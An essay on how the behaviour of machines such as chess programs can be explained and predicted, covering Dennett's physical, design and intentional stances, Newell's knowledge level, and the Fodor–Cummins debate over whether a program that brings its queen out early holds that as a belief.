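# Explaining a machine's behaviour: circuits, reasons and prediction

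## Three ways to predict what a machine will do

An engineer can explain what a computing device does by following the currents through its components, a programmer by following its instructions, and a user by saying what the device is trying to do and what information it has. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how these explanations fit together, and in particular about whether the words "belief" and "goal" refer to anything in the machine. Chess programs are a convenient test case because the rules of chess are exact, everyone agrees on the goal, and people can check each move against what an explanation led them to expect.

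Suppose a chess program could capture its opponent's knight but pushes a pawn instead. One explanation is that the electrical state of the processor and memory when the opponent's move came in led, by the laws of physics, to the state that put the pawn move on the screen. Another is that the program's instructions made it work through possible continuations, score them and output the move with the best score. A spectator would more likely say that the program left the knight alone because taking it would have meant losing its rook, which it wants to keep. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) explains a refused knight this way in *True Believers*. All three explanations can be true of the same move, but they differ in what a person must know to give them and in what they let that person predict.

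### How a chess program picks a move

The legal moves in a chess position are those the rules allow, often about thirty in the middle of a game. A classical program uses search: it lists all its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on up to a set limit. With thirty moves a turn, looking four half-moves ahead (two by each side) already means 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. No program can follow every line to checkmate, so it stops at the limit and applies an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number. The simplest kind counts pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight and five for a rook, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's own.

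Search then carries these numbers back up to the present position, on the assumption that each side plays what is best for itself. Write e(p) for the evaluation of a position p and v(p) for its value after search:

- at the depth limit, v(p) = e(p);
- where the program is to move, v(p) is the largest value among the positions it can reach in one move;
- where the opponent is to move, v(p) is the smallest.

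Suppose material is level in the example and the opponent can answer the capture with a check that also attacks the rook. The king has to move, and the opponent takes the rook. The program scores that line at 3 − 5 = −2 and the pawn move at 0, so it pushes the pawn. But the opponent takes the rook on the fourth half-move, so with a limit of three, the same program scores the capture at +3 and takes the knight.

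Many newer chess programs contain a policy network, a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability without search. It might give a pawn push 0.6 and a capture 0.02. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that training adjusts, and nobody programs in the value of a rook. Some programs use a policy network alone, and others use one to decide which lines to search first.

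Players and programs have an Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with their results. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead about 0.91. Elo ratings can therefore be used to predict scores, but not moves.

### The three stances

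Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, sorted predictions of a chess computer by the assumptions behind them, and called each way of predicting a stance.

Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a device's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature, without assuming anything about what the device is for. In principle, one could predict a chess computer's move by tracing the effects of the incoming energy through the whole machine. In practice, this usually fails because too many physical variables matter and nobody knows their values. The stance works best for breakdowns, where one simple fact can be enough to predict that a computer won't respond, such as that it isn't plugged in.

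Someone taking the *design stance* ignores most of the physics and assumes that each part, or the program, does the job its designer gave it. Someone with the program's listing can work out its move by following the instructions. Predicting when an alarm clock will ring takes less work, and almost anyone can do it without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives the clock. The design stance can't be used to predict malfunctions. Dennett remarks that one has to go back to the physics to predict what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

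Dennett allows the parts in a design-stance explanation to be strategy-generators, multipliers or single transistors, so even a wiring diagram belongs to the design stance if its reader assumes that every transistor switches when it should. A *circuit-level explanation*, which explains a device's behaviour by its components and their causal connections, can therefore belong to more than one stance. It can describe what the components are for, or only what they do, including any faults. The difference matters more with neural networks, because training sets the connections between units and no designer gives each unit a job.

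Someone taking the *intentional stance* ascribes goals and information to a device and works out what it would be rational for the device to do. In philosophy, "intentional" covers beliefs, desires, hopes and fears as well as intentions, so an *intentional explanation* cites what a system believes, wants or intends. A chess computer's goals are checkmate and, as steps towards it, winning pieces and guarding its own. Its information includes where the pieces stand, and might include the fact that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead. Some of the computer's information may be wrong, and the prediction must then be based on the wrong information.

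The intentional stance keeps the design stance's assumption that nothing is broken and adds the assumption that the design is good. The chess program that searches only three half-moves ahead violates the second assumption. It takes the knight, and an observer who expected it to see the danger to its rook predicts the wrong move. Other wrong predictions are the observer's fault. The observer may have ascribed the wrong goals, or goals that leave several moves equally good, or may be a weaker player than the program and unable to find the rational move. Dennett still thought the intentional stance worth using on chess computers, mainly because the design and physical stances had become impractical.

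In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels much like Dennett's, and held that a complete understanding of an information-processing device requires understanding it at all three. The top level is the problem the device solves and the reason it solves that problem. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference. The middle level is the procedure and the way of writing numbers it uses, such as adding decimal digits from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A chess program's problem is to find the move with the best outcome it can force, its procedure may be search with an evaluation function, and its hardware is a set of chips.

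Hardware corresponds roughly to the physical stance, procedure to the design stance and problem to the intentional stance, but the match is imperfect. A standard example of the design stance is someone who reads the alarm time off a clock's dial, knowing what the clock is for but nothing about its procedure. *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1990), describes the design stance as understanding an object through what it is designed to accomplish, which sounds more like Marr's top level than the middle one. Marr also explains what a cash register computes without ascribing beliefs to it, whereas the intentional stance requires ascribing some. Finally, the levels are parts of one complete understanding, while people choose among the stances according to what they know and what they need.

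### Simulating, explaining, anticipating

Someone with a copy of the chess program and a faster computer can find out its next move by running the copy. This is simulation, which means reproducing what the machine does step by step. It gives the right answer but may not show why the program made that move. Explaining the move means saying what it depended on. Anticipation means saying beforehand what the machine will do in a situation that nobody has yet run. A person can do any one of these without the others. Someone with a tally of the program's past replies in an opening may anticipate its next reply very well without being able to explain it. A commentator can tell a convincing story about a move after it is played, but would have told an equally convincing one about the opposite move.

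A decade earlier, McCarthy (1979) had stressed the difference between simulating and anticipating in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He imagines having a program's complete listing, so that simulation could in principle determine everything it will do without using the notion of belief. There would still be reasons to ascribe beliefs. An observer usually cannot read off the program's current state, the simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the observer may not know enough about the program's surroundings to start it. Ascribed beliefs may also support general statements that no finite number of runs could establish, such as "It will not give up a rook for a knight", which applies even to positions that nobody has tried.

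A thought experiment in the same work shows that prediction can be limited even when the physics is fully known. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. A cell that is off comes on when exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on when two or three of them are. Its inventor John Conway and the programmer Bill Gosper showed that patterns on this grid can act as general-purpose computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagines such patterns as robots that compete and cooperate, and that know both the rule and the starting arrangement of their world. They can simulate its history exactly, but the simulation runs more slowly than the world, so it never catches up with the present. No fast method can work for every pattern either, because a robot that had one could predict its own next act and then do something else.

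McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would need to ascribe purposes and beliefs to other robots, but admitted he had no idea how to prove it. He was right to be cautious, because the argument shows only that robots need some shortcut, not that beliefs and purposes are the shortcut that works.

Under McCarthy's counterfactual test for explanations, a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying the test requires a model in which the intention can vary while everything else stays fixed. McCarthy's example is two ski instructors who watch a pupil fall. One says that bent knees would have prevented the fall, and the other says that the pupil's weight was not on the downhill ski. They can settle the matter with a film of the run because both accept a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables.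 People have to examine a given chess program to find out whether it has separate variables of this kind, including one that corresponds to "wants to keep the rook".

### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

In the same 1979 work, McCarthy distinguishes legitimate ascriptions of belief from useful ones, which critics of mental language tend to conflate. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. McCarthy allows a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. He considers these ascriptions legitimate but of very modest use, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. Ascription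 is most straightforward when people know a machine's structure but most useful when they do not, so people are often least able to check the ascriptions they most need.

For example, McCarthy's own house was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a valve had stuck, so the controller could not shut off the hot water. Thinking in terms of false beliefs usefully gave the household two specific things to check, but the answer came from the physical stance.

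McCarthy thought Dennett had been too generous to the chess programs of the time, whose beliefs were almost always about particular positions and hardly ever about chess in general. By that standard, it was legitimate to say that a program knew a particular capture would lose a rook, but not that it believed a backward pawn was a good target, even if that description fit its move, because no program then could represent such a general idea.

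Arguments about ascription often depend on the word "heuristic", which has two meanings. In computing, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that a program uses, such as counting a rook as five points. When a critic says that intentional talk is *only a heuristic*, they mean that it is a shortcut for the observer and describes nothing in the machine. Dennett, who resists this view, presents it as the claim that an intentional reading of a thermostat is a "crutch" for people of limited mechanical aptitude, and that engineers can do without it. Whether a program uses heuristics does not settle whether talk of its goals is only a heuristic.

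### Three questions for any explanation

One test of an explanation is whether it predicted anything in advance. Dennett's example of one that fails is that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We already knew the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit that.

An explanation should also hold in new conditions. If the chess program wants to save its rook, it should also refuse the bait when the bait is a bishop, or when the threat to the rook comes from another side of the board. An explanation that fits only the position that prompted it does little more than describe that position.

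We can test an explanation by changing what it names and checking whether the behaviour changes. This is easy in a program that counts pieces. If we lower the value of a rook from five points to two, the line that begins with the capture is worth 3 − 2 = +1, which is better than the pawn move's 0, so the program should now take the knight. If it still doesn't, losing the rook was not the reason. A policy network has no labelled number to lower, so the experimenter must first find out what inside the network, if anything, represents the rook's value.

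## Dennett's chess computer: predicting moves by assuming good play

A person playing against a chess program has to predict its moves, usually without having seen its instructions and with a clock running. The player cannot stop the game, lower the value the program assigns to a rook and see whether its move changes. Dennett built his 1971 argument for the intentional stance around this problem, so the argument starts as practical advice about how to avoid losing.

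### The argument

Dennett wrote that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program's instructions, and that tracing the physics was hopeless for everyone. But a player facing the program still knows the rules, the aim of the game and where the pieces stand. From these the player can work out the program's best move, and if the programmers did their job well, the program will play it often enough to make the method useful.

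Here, "rational" means little more than "well designed for the purpose". A rational move is the one that best serves the program's goals, given the rules and the information it has. The goals need weights because they can conflict. For example, winning a pawn may expose the king. The program can choose a rational move without being conscious or reflecting on the choice.

Dennett considers it a small step from information and goals to beliefs and desires. A person who owns an encyclopedia in a language they cannot read has information but cannot act on it. The program must have its information in a stronger sense, because it uses it to choose a move, and that is close to believing it. Replacing "belief" with "belief-analogue" would not change the prediction, so Dennett sets aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. He defines an *intentional system* as anything whose behaviour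 we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

The choice of stance depends on the job. An opponent needs the intentional stance. A programmer who wants to improve the machine's play needs the design stance, to find the part of the program behind a bad move, and a repairman working on a machine that has stopped working needs the physical stance. The same person can do all three jobs without contradiction. Dennett adds that an opponent can refuse to ascribe goals to the computer, but will then have to "accept its checkmates".

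This is a good argument for using the intentional stance at the board, but it doesn't show what is inside the machine, as Dennett acknowledged. He was willing to bet that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. We can predict this without knowing how a mathematician multiplies, and the prediction would hold just as well for Martians with whom we could converse. Similarly, a player who correctly expects a program to recapture a queen has not learned whether it uses search or a policy network. Dennett described such predictions as taking out a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must later repay by finding mechanisms that produce the behaviour without any intelligence of their own.

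### How much the assumption narrows the field

Dennett called these predictions "very precarious". The player is left unsure of the program's next move when several moves are equally good, when the program's goals or information are in doubt, or when the player is weak at chess. A flaw in the program's design is worse because it can make the player confidently wrong, and taking the intentional stance gives the player no warning of it.

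An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Uncertainty about a move can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the predictor gives the possible moves probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and for n equally likely moves this is simply log₂ n. Suppose the program has 32 legal moves.

| What the predictor assumes | Probabilities | Uncertainty |
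| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rules | 32 moves, equally likely | 5 bits |
| The program will certainly play one of four good moves | 4 moves, equally likely | 2 bits |
| It will very probably play one of the four | the 4 share 0.9, the other 28 share 0.1 | 2.75 bits |
| It has just lost its queen and must recapture | 1 move has 0.99, the other 31 share 0.01 | 0.13 bits |

Assuming good play therefore removes at most three of the five bits, unless the position forces the reply, in which case it removes nearly all of them. The predictor in the third row is more sensible than the one in the second, who assigns zero probability to 28 legal moves.

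The third predictor also does badly when the program plays badly. Its surprise at a move is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that move. This is about 2.2 bits for each of the four good moves and about 8.1 for each of the other 28. A blind guesser, which treats all 32 moves alike, always has a surprise of 5 bits. If the program picks a good move a fraction q of the time, the third predictor's average surprise is 2.2q + 8.1(1 − q). This is below 5, and so better than blind guessing, only when q is more than about 0.52.

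The calculation shows only what assuming good play can add to a prediction, and when it makes the prediction worse. How often people or machines can name the exact move has to be measured, as researchers later did with neural networks called Maia.

### Predicting a stronger player

Anyone who could predict every move the program would make, even by running a copy of it, could play those moves and so play as well as the program does. A weaker player without such help therefore cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, but can still be almost certain of losing.

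The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this kind of prediction in two posts in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky is a weak player, but he can predict some things about Kasparov's moves. Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next turn if he can prevent it. He probably will not leave his queen where Yudkowsky can take it, and if he does, it may be a sacrifice whose purpose Yudkowsky has missed. Beyond this, Yudkowsky can only assign probabilities to the legal moves, which would be somewhat better than treating them all as equally likely.

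Suppose a computer picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that Yudkowsky gave for Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky would make the same forecast for both opponents on every turn. But Kasparov would crush him, while he would easily beat the computer, because it would sometimes play the terrible moves to which he had given a small chance. He expects to win when the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, but to lose when Kasparov makes one, because Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

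A reasoner with unlimited computing power would be inconsistent to give two opponents the same probabilities for every move but different probabilities for the result, because it could calculate the probability of each result from the move probabilities along every possible game. Yudkowsky answers that no human has probabilities over entire games. A reasoner who could work through entire games would also see which moves were strong, and would stop making the same forecast for both opponents. Kasparov chooses moves based on features of the position that Yudkowsky cannot see, whereas the computer picks its moves at random using only Yudkowsky's own guesses.

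In the second post, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what someone who cannot predict Kasparov's moves means by calling him a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky would guess the same move for both men in any given position. The belief is that the game will end in one of the positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would count against it. It does not cover the opening, the plan, the length of the game or the final arrangement of the pieces. Elo ratings put numbers on beliefs of this kind.

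Predicting the stronger player's moves can be much harder than predicting the result. Suppose each of those moves leaves the predictor with 2 bits of uncertainty, even if the predictor learns the opponent's replies as the game goes on. Over 40 moves that makes 80 bits, equivalent to about 10²⁴ equally likely sequences. A predictor who is 95 per cent sure that the stronger player will win has less than 0.3 bits of uncertainty about whether that player wins.

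Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at any given junction, but he expects to reach the airport, and would expect the same if the friend lived in another part of town. To predict this, he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. If he is wrong about any of these, he may miss the plane.

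Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* replied that there was nothing special about being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A pinball's path is hard to calculate, but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps a room at 20 °C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people are in the room. Discussion of a 2012 rerun of the post included another example, a fair coin. Nobody can predict a single toss, but over many tosses the share of heads will be close to half.

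The coin objection is the easiest to answer. Nearly all long sequences of tosses contain about half heads, so the forecast rules out almost none of them, whereas very few ways of moving the pieces would beat a grandmaster. Another reader answered the pinball objection by saying that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will go, without mentioning where it is "trying" to go. Yudkowsky cannot predict who will win from the probabilities he gave to Kasparov's moves alone, because he also has to know that Kasparov is playing to win.

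The thermostat is a harder case, because it varies what it does to reach a fixed result. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) allows explanations by belief and desire only when they unite episodes that have nothing simpler in common. An animal that hunts in many ways, set off by many different sights and smells, meets this condition, and an observer can predict that "It will go after that rabbit somehow". A sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical does not, because that one rule covers everything it does. Nor does a thermostat that closes a switch whenever the room is too cold. A chess program may save an attacked rook by moving it, blocking the attack, taking the attacker or threatening something more valuable. It is hard to say what these moves have in common without mentioning that the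 program keeps its rook.

Bennett thought that an intentional ascription should have to bring out a pattern that a simpler description would miss. He thought Dennett needed this condition and had never made it official. Without it, the intentional stance is too easy to defend by saying that people may look at things however they like.

In a discussion of AI systems under jbkjr's online essay on Dennett, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the researcher Rohin Shah objected that a good fit with past behaviour is not enough to justify predictions about new circumstances. jbkjr agreed that such predictions need further assumptions about how the system works inside. In Kasparov's case, a long record against strong opponents mostly makes up for not knowing the inner workings, because the next game will be much like the earlier ones. If a program has only played standard chess, its record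 is a much weaker basis for predicting how it would do under changed rules.

### Predicting mistakes

A predictor who assumes good play will be wrong every time a player repeats a habitual mistake. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) made this the centre of his case against Dennett in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published three decades earlier. His example is a boy at a lemonade stand who short-changes him by two cents. Dennett had written in 1971 that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other person lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later question the person's rationality. Stich finds this plainly false, because people would first think that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or meant to cheat.

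We often explain what people do by citing their mistakes. An astronaut might send a spacecraft into a spin because he got a hand calculation wrong, or because he forgot to allow for the pull of an asteroid he could see through the window. Stich argues that if a belief is by definition something a perfectly rational system would believe, then these explanations make no sense, and psychologists who study errors of reasoning have nothing coherent to study.

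Dennett accepted part of the conclusion. In passages that Stich quotes, he says that intentional explanation puts the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". He knew that chess players still predict lapses, for instance that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He regarded these predictions as loose generalisations about human weakness, and thought that anyone making them rigorous would restate them from the design or the physical stance. He also opposed writing a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief, which would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess that allowed up to k illegal moves in a legal game.

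Elsewhere Dennett conceded that people constantly correct their predictions with what experience has taught them about others, but he insisted that this lore rests on a framework of assumed rationality. *True Believers*, which jbkjr quotes on this point, describes a procedure in which the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. The 1971 paper had already described how predictions from beliefs and desires may become more and more cumbersome as exceptions accumulate, until the predictor has dropped the assumption of rationality and is working from the design stance.

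Stich would rather start from ourselves, mistakes included, than from perfection. On his account, saying that someone believes it is raining means saying that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" in earnest. This explains why some errors are easier to accept than others. Stich imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. His data implied the danger, but only by way of a theorem that a mathematician proved six months after the accident, so nobody finds it hard to believe that Oscar missed the danger. Otto, a junior employee, has memorised the rule that a flashing red light means evacuation. He sees the light, is paying attention, and says that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. In Otto's case, people look for a hidden motive because they cannot imagine making that mistake themselves.

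The program that searches only three half-moves ahead, and so takes the knight and loses its rook, is a fair test of both views. A player who knows about the limit will predict the capture. Stich can say that the player is ascribing an ordinary gap in what the program sees, and Dennett can say that the player has moved partly to the design stance. But the player can only have learned of the limit from the program's earlier mistakes or its code, not by asking what was rational. To that extent Stich's objection succeeds. In the illustrative numbers above, a predictor who relies on good play is surprised by about 8 bits each time the program falls into such a trap. A predictor who knows about the limit and gives the capture a probability of 0.95 is surprised by less than a tenth of a bit.

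Stich's replacement, though, suits people better than machines. Most players can imagine overlooking a trap, but hardly anyone can imagine playing like a program that sees every trap within three half-moves and none at four. It seems more practical to predict such a program by starting from the best move and adjusting for the program's known defects. Chess also spares Dennett another of Stich's complaints, that nobody has a general theory of what a person ought to believe or want. For example, it is unclear whether Descartes should have believed his own theory of vortices. In chess, the rules at least settle what the player should want.

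### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) reached nearly the same idea from engineering in *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer in terms of currents and voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level, and symbolic expressions at the program level, which Newell also calls the symbol level. Each level has its own laws, so a programmer can work without knowing about circuits. Newell proposed another level above the program level, at which the computer is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. Under the law of this level, the *principle of rationality*, an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

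Newell knew Dennett's work and thought they were describing the same class of systems. But he read Dennett as making the levels depend on the observer, whereas he held that they are real. He argued that a level is more than a way of looking at a system, because not every system has it. For example, engineers can describe only some circuits in terms of bits. Similarly, it is an open question whether a given program behaves like something that uses its knowledge to reach its goals. This is a good reason to think that such a description can be true or false of a machine. The two disagree less than it might seem, since Dennett also held, as jbkjr stresses, that how well the intentional stance predicts a system is an objective matter.

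A complete description of a program and its inputs determines what the program will do. The new level differs from the others because even a complete description of an agent's goals and knowledge often does not determine what the agent will do. Newell called this "radical incompleteness" and illustrated it with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which a beautiful rival, and must signal to her lover which one to open. The story ends without revealing her choice, and even someone who knew everything she knew and wanted could not work it out.

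Newell's principle does not require an agent to find the best action, and a further principle selects every action that leads to the goal. When four moves serve a chess program equally well, the knowledge level cannot predict which one it will play, which leaves two bits of uncertainty. The choice may simply depend on the order in which the program lists its moves, if it keeps the first of those with equal scores. That order is a program-level detail, unrelated to the program's goals or knowledge.

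Newell also faced the problem of mistakes. At the knowledge level an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so anyone who knew the rules of chess would know the best move in every position. Newell accepted that this is often a poor approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but badly for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He observed that in practice people use mixed models, which add a few facts about processing, such as that people forget and need time to think. An example for a chess program is "It wants checkmate and knows the rules, but looks only three half-moves ahead."

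It is also difficult to find out what an agent knows. A single chess position gives rise to an unlimited number of facts that could matter, such as whether the queen can take a pawn now, next move, or only after the bishop has gone. An observer cannot list them all. In Newell's account, observers decide what the agent might know by considering what they could find out from the same position. An observer who is weak at chess will therefore tend to underestimate what a strong program knows.

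A strong observer can sometimes predict a program's moves better by using its earlier choices as evidence. The issue of *AI Magazine* that printed Newell's address also carried notes on a game between a human player and the program CHESS 4.9, written by an expert who had commented on the game in front of an audience. The program could have won a pawn but instead moved its bishop to a commanding square. After White's reply, the commentator realised that the program would not have passed up a pawn without a reason. He looked for one and found that the program's next move would be another bishop move, which he thought won everything. The program played that move, but the organisers later learned that it had calculated a different continuation from the collapse he foresaw, and an advantage of seven-tenths of a pawn.

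## The program that brought its queen out too early

The commentator on CHESS 4.9 predicted a single move. Dennett also reports a prediction about a program's habit. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival program to him by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is worth about nine pawns, so it usually has to retreat when a knight or a bishop attacks it. If a player brings it out in the first few moves, the opponent can bring out new pieces and attack the queen at the same time. The designer said an opponent could usually count on chasing this program's queen around the board.

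According to Dennett, the program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from computations about other things.

The remark ascribes a false belief to the program, and we can predict a mistake by assuming that the program acts sensibly on that belief. An observer can learn of this flaw, like the three-half-move limit, only from the program's games or its code.

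Dennett told the story in a review of *The Language of Thought* (1975), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, and reprinted the review in *Brainstorms* (1978). Dennett meant the story to apply to people too. He saw no reason to expect the beliefs we ascribe to one another to correspond to brain processes any more directly than the belief about the queen corresponded to something in the program.

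### Why Fodor wants a symbol

Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. In this example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, her belief is about juice and also helps move her legs. It is not obvious how one state can do both. On a common view, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, which is an abstract object. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia (1998) raises the puzzle of how a relation to such an object could give mental states the power to cause things.

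Fodor's solution is to put a physical symbol in between. Mary has something like a sentence in her head, which means that there is juice in the refrigerator and which has physical effects. Dennett later defined explicit representation in a similar way, in a passage that Chandler (2000) quotes in *On Being Inexplicit*. A system represents information explicitly if it has, in the right place, a physically structured object with a meaning, such as a string of symbols, and a mechanism for reading that object.

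Computers show how a symbol's effects can fit its meaning. Suppose a machine searches for a string of the form "if P then Q" together with the string "P", and then writes "Q". It responds only to the shapes of the strings, but whenever the first two are true, the third is true as well. The machine therefore gets from truths to truths without using what the strings mean. Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) compares a symbol's shape to the geometry of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. Fodor regarded this idea as the one real advance over theories from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which ideas led to other ideas by association and nothing explained why one thought should follow sensibly from another.

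This is a strong argument because it addresses how a desire could cause behaviour, which the intentional stance does not explain. A player can predict that a program will save its rook without knowing how "wanting to keep the rook" could cause anything. Fodor's account of how it could works only if something in the machine carries the content of the desire. The program that brings its queen out early looks like a counterexample, because ascribing a desire to it predicts its moves even though nothing in the machine carries that content.

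Fodor saw that two easy replies would fail. The chess program acts on its principle in game after game, so we can't say that it holds the belief only potentially, in the way that most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having thought about it. Nor can we assume that the program at least represents the more detailed rules that produce the habit, because engineers can build a rule into the wiring, and every machine must have some rules of this kind. Fodor remarks that if a computer's principles were all merely written down inside it, it would be like a blackboard with the principles chalked on it, and nothing would happen when someone switched it on.

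Fodor therefore distinguished the rules of a thought process from the thoughts they operate on. Only the thoughts must be explicitly represented, a requirement he summed up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". A chess program that computes over positions must represent those positions. It has to represent "get the queen out early" only if consulting that principle is a step in its computation, and Fodor assumed that in Dennett's example it was not. On that assumption, the thought never occurs in the machine, so it never causes a move. Fodor treated attributing the thought to the program as a derivative case, somewhat as a chemist treats the water in the Charles River. People are right to say the river contains water, but the chemist's statement that water is H₂O is about pure samples.

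Dennett's review quotes a stronger claim from Fodor's 1975 book, that organisms are distinctive because a representation of the rules they follow helps to cause their behaviour. Dennett objected that a diving bell settles at its equilibrium depth through smaller and smaller corrections, and nobody thinks it computes the depth. He asked whether a fish that finds its depth is so different. Fodor's later version does not require represented rules, so the early queen no longer refutes it. Chandler complains that Fodor now holds that beliefs are inner representations except when they aren't. This is a little unfair, because Fodor gives a test for the exceptions, whether the thought occurs as a step in the process. A programmer can apply that test to a chess program, but it is much harder to apply to a person, and Dennett and Fodor disagreed mainly about people.

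### Four programs with one habit

Dennett did not explain how the program came to bring its queen out early. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins described several mechanisms that could produce this behaviour. He first corrected Dennett's framing of the problem, arguing that the relevant representations are those that exist in the system while it runs, and that a search through the program's text can miss some of them.

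In one possible version, the *Goal program*, the text contains an instruction to respond to a certain circumstance by setting up the goal of deploying the piece with the highest current rating. The text does not mention the queen, but if the circumstance regularly arises early in the game, when the queen has the highest rating, the system will construct the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN and act on it. Cummins suspected that the real program worked this way, since programmers easily do such things by accident. He also found the case boring, because the goal is explicitly represented after all and Fodor has nothing to explain away.

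In the *Order program*, the information is implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Cummins's simplest example is a system that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, although no symbol in its memory means this. The Order program tries moves with its lowest-rated pieces first, and goes on to a higher-rated piece only if it has found no acceptable move. The designer expected this to keep the queen at home, but also tuned the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game and gave a lot of weight to aggression. Few opening moves with pawns and knights are aggressive enough to pass, so the program soon tries moves with the queen.

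Part of the explanation for the *Centre program*'s behaviour lies outside the machine. Cummins compares the program to directions to his house that list only left and right turns and the number of houses to pass. The directions don't state where he lives, and nobody could work it out from them and the starting address alone. A person has to follow them through the streets or on a detailed map. The Centre program has a set of poor tactics for seizing the middle of the board. Good opponents can frustrate these tactics, and very good ones can create a position in which the program has to bring out its queen to protect its knights. Strong players tend to find the same answer to the same tactics, so this happens in game after game. Cummins notes that if anyone has the goal of getting the queen out, it is the opponent.

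Finally, the *Rule program* contains the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN, which it carries out without ever representing. Cummins says this program does not believe it should get its queen out early, although it looks like the best case for saying that a program does.

### Executing a rule and believing it

Cummins denies that the Rule program believes the queen should come out early, though he allows that the programmer believed it and that the program behaves as if it believed it too. A rubber band behaves as if it followed the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH, and nobody credits it with a belief. The program does represent the position on the board and that the game is at an early stage. It can use these representations as premises in working out a move and, if it is able to learn, check them against evidence. It cannot do either with the instruction about the queen,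 and Cummins counts these two abilities among the main things that distinguish beliefs from other states.

A second example shows why this matters. A novice at repairs believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. When a toaster doesn't start, the novice infers from this belief that the plug needs checking. An expert instead follows the rule of checking the plug whenever an appliance doesn't start. The expert is faster, and the two tend to make different kinds of mistake. They would also differ on a task nobody had prepared them for. Suppose each wants to make sure that an electric saw can't start while they change the blade. The novice can work out from the belief that the saw should be unplugged. The expert's rule doesn't help, because it applies only to appliances that have failed to start.

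One could object that the instruction is represented somewhere, since the program is stored on a disk. Cummins replies that it is represented to the interpreter, the separate software that reads and carries out the program's instructions. The chess program has no access to the file, and if engineers built the same program directly into a chip, there would be no file. Dennett had made a similar point against Fodor in his review, that a thing is a representation only for someone or something that uses it.

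Another objection is that the Rule program has a kind of practical knowledge, as a cyclist does. Cummins accepts that people talk this way about thinking systems, but notes that they do not say rubber bands know how to stretch. He would reserve the phrase "procedural knowledge" for a rule stored in the system's memory, like the repair rule above. He still thinks that an executed rule puts information into the system and that any explanation of the system's behaviour must include it, since stored knowledge has no effect until some instruction uses it. This is close to Fodor's point about the blackboard.

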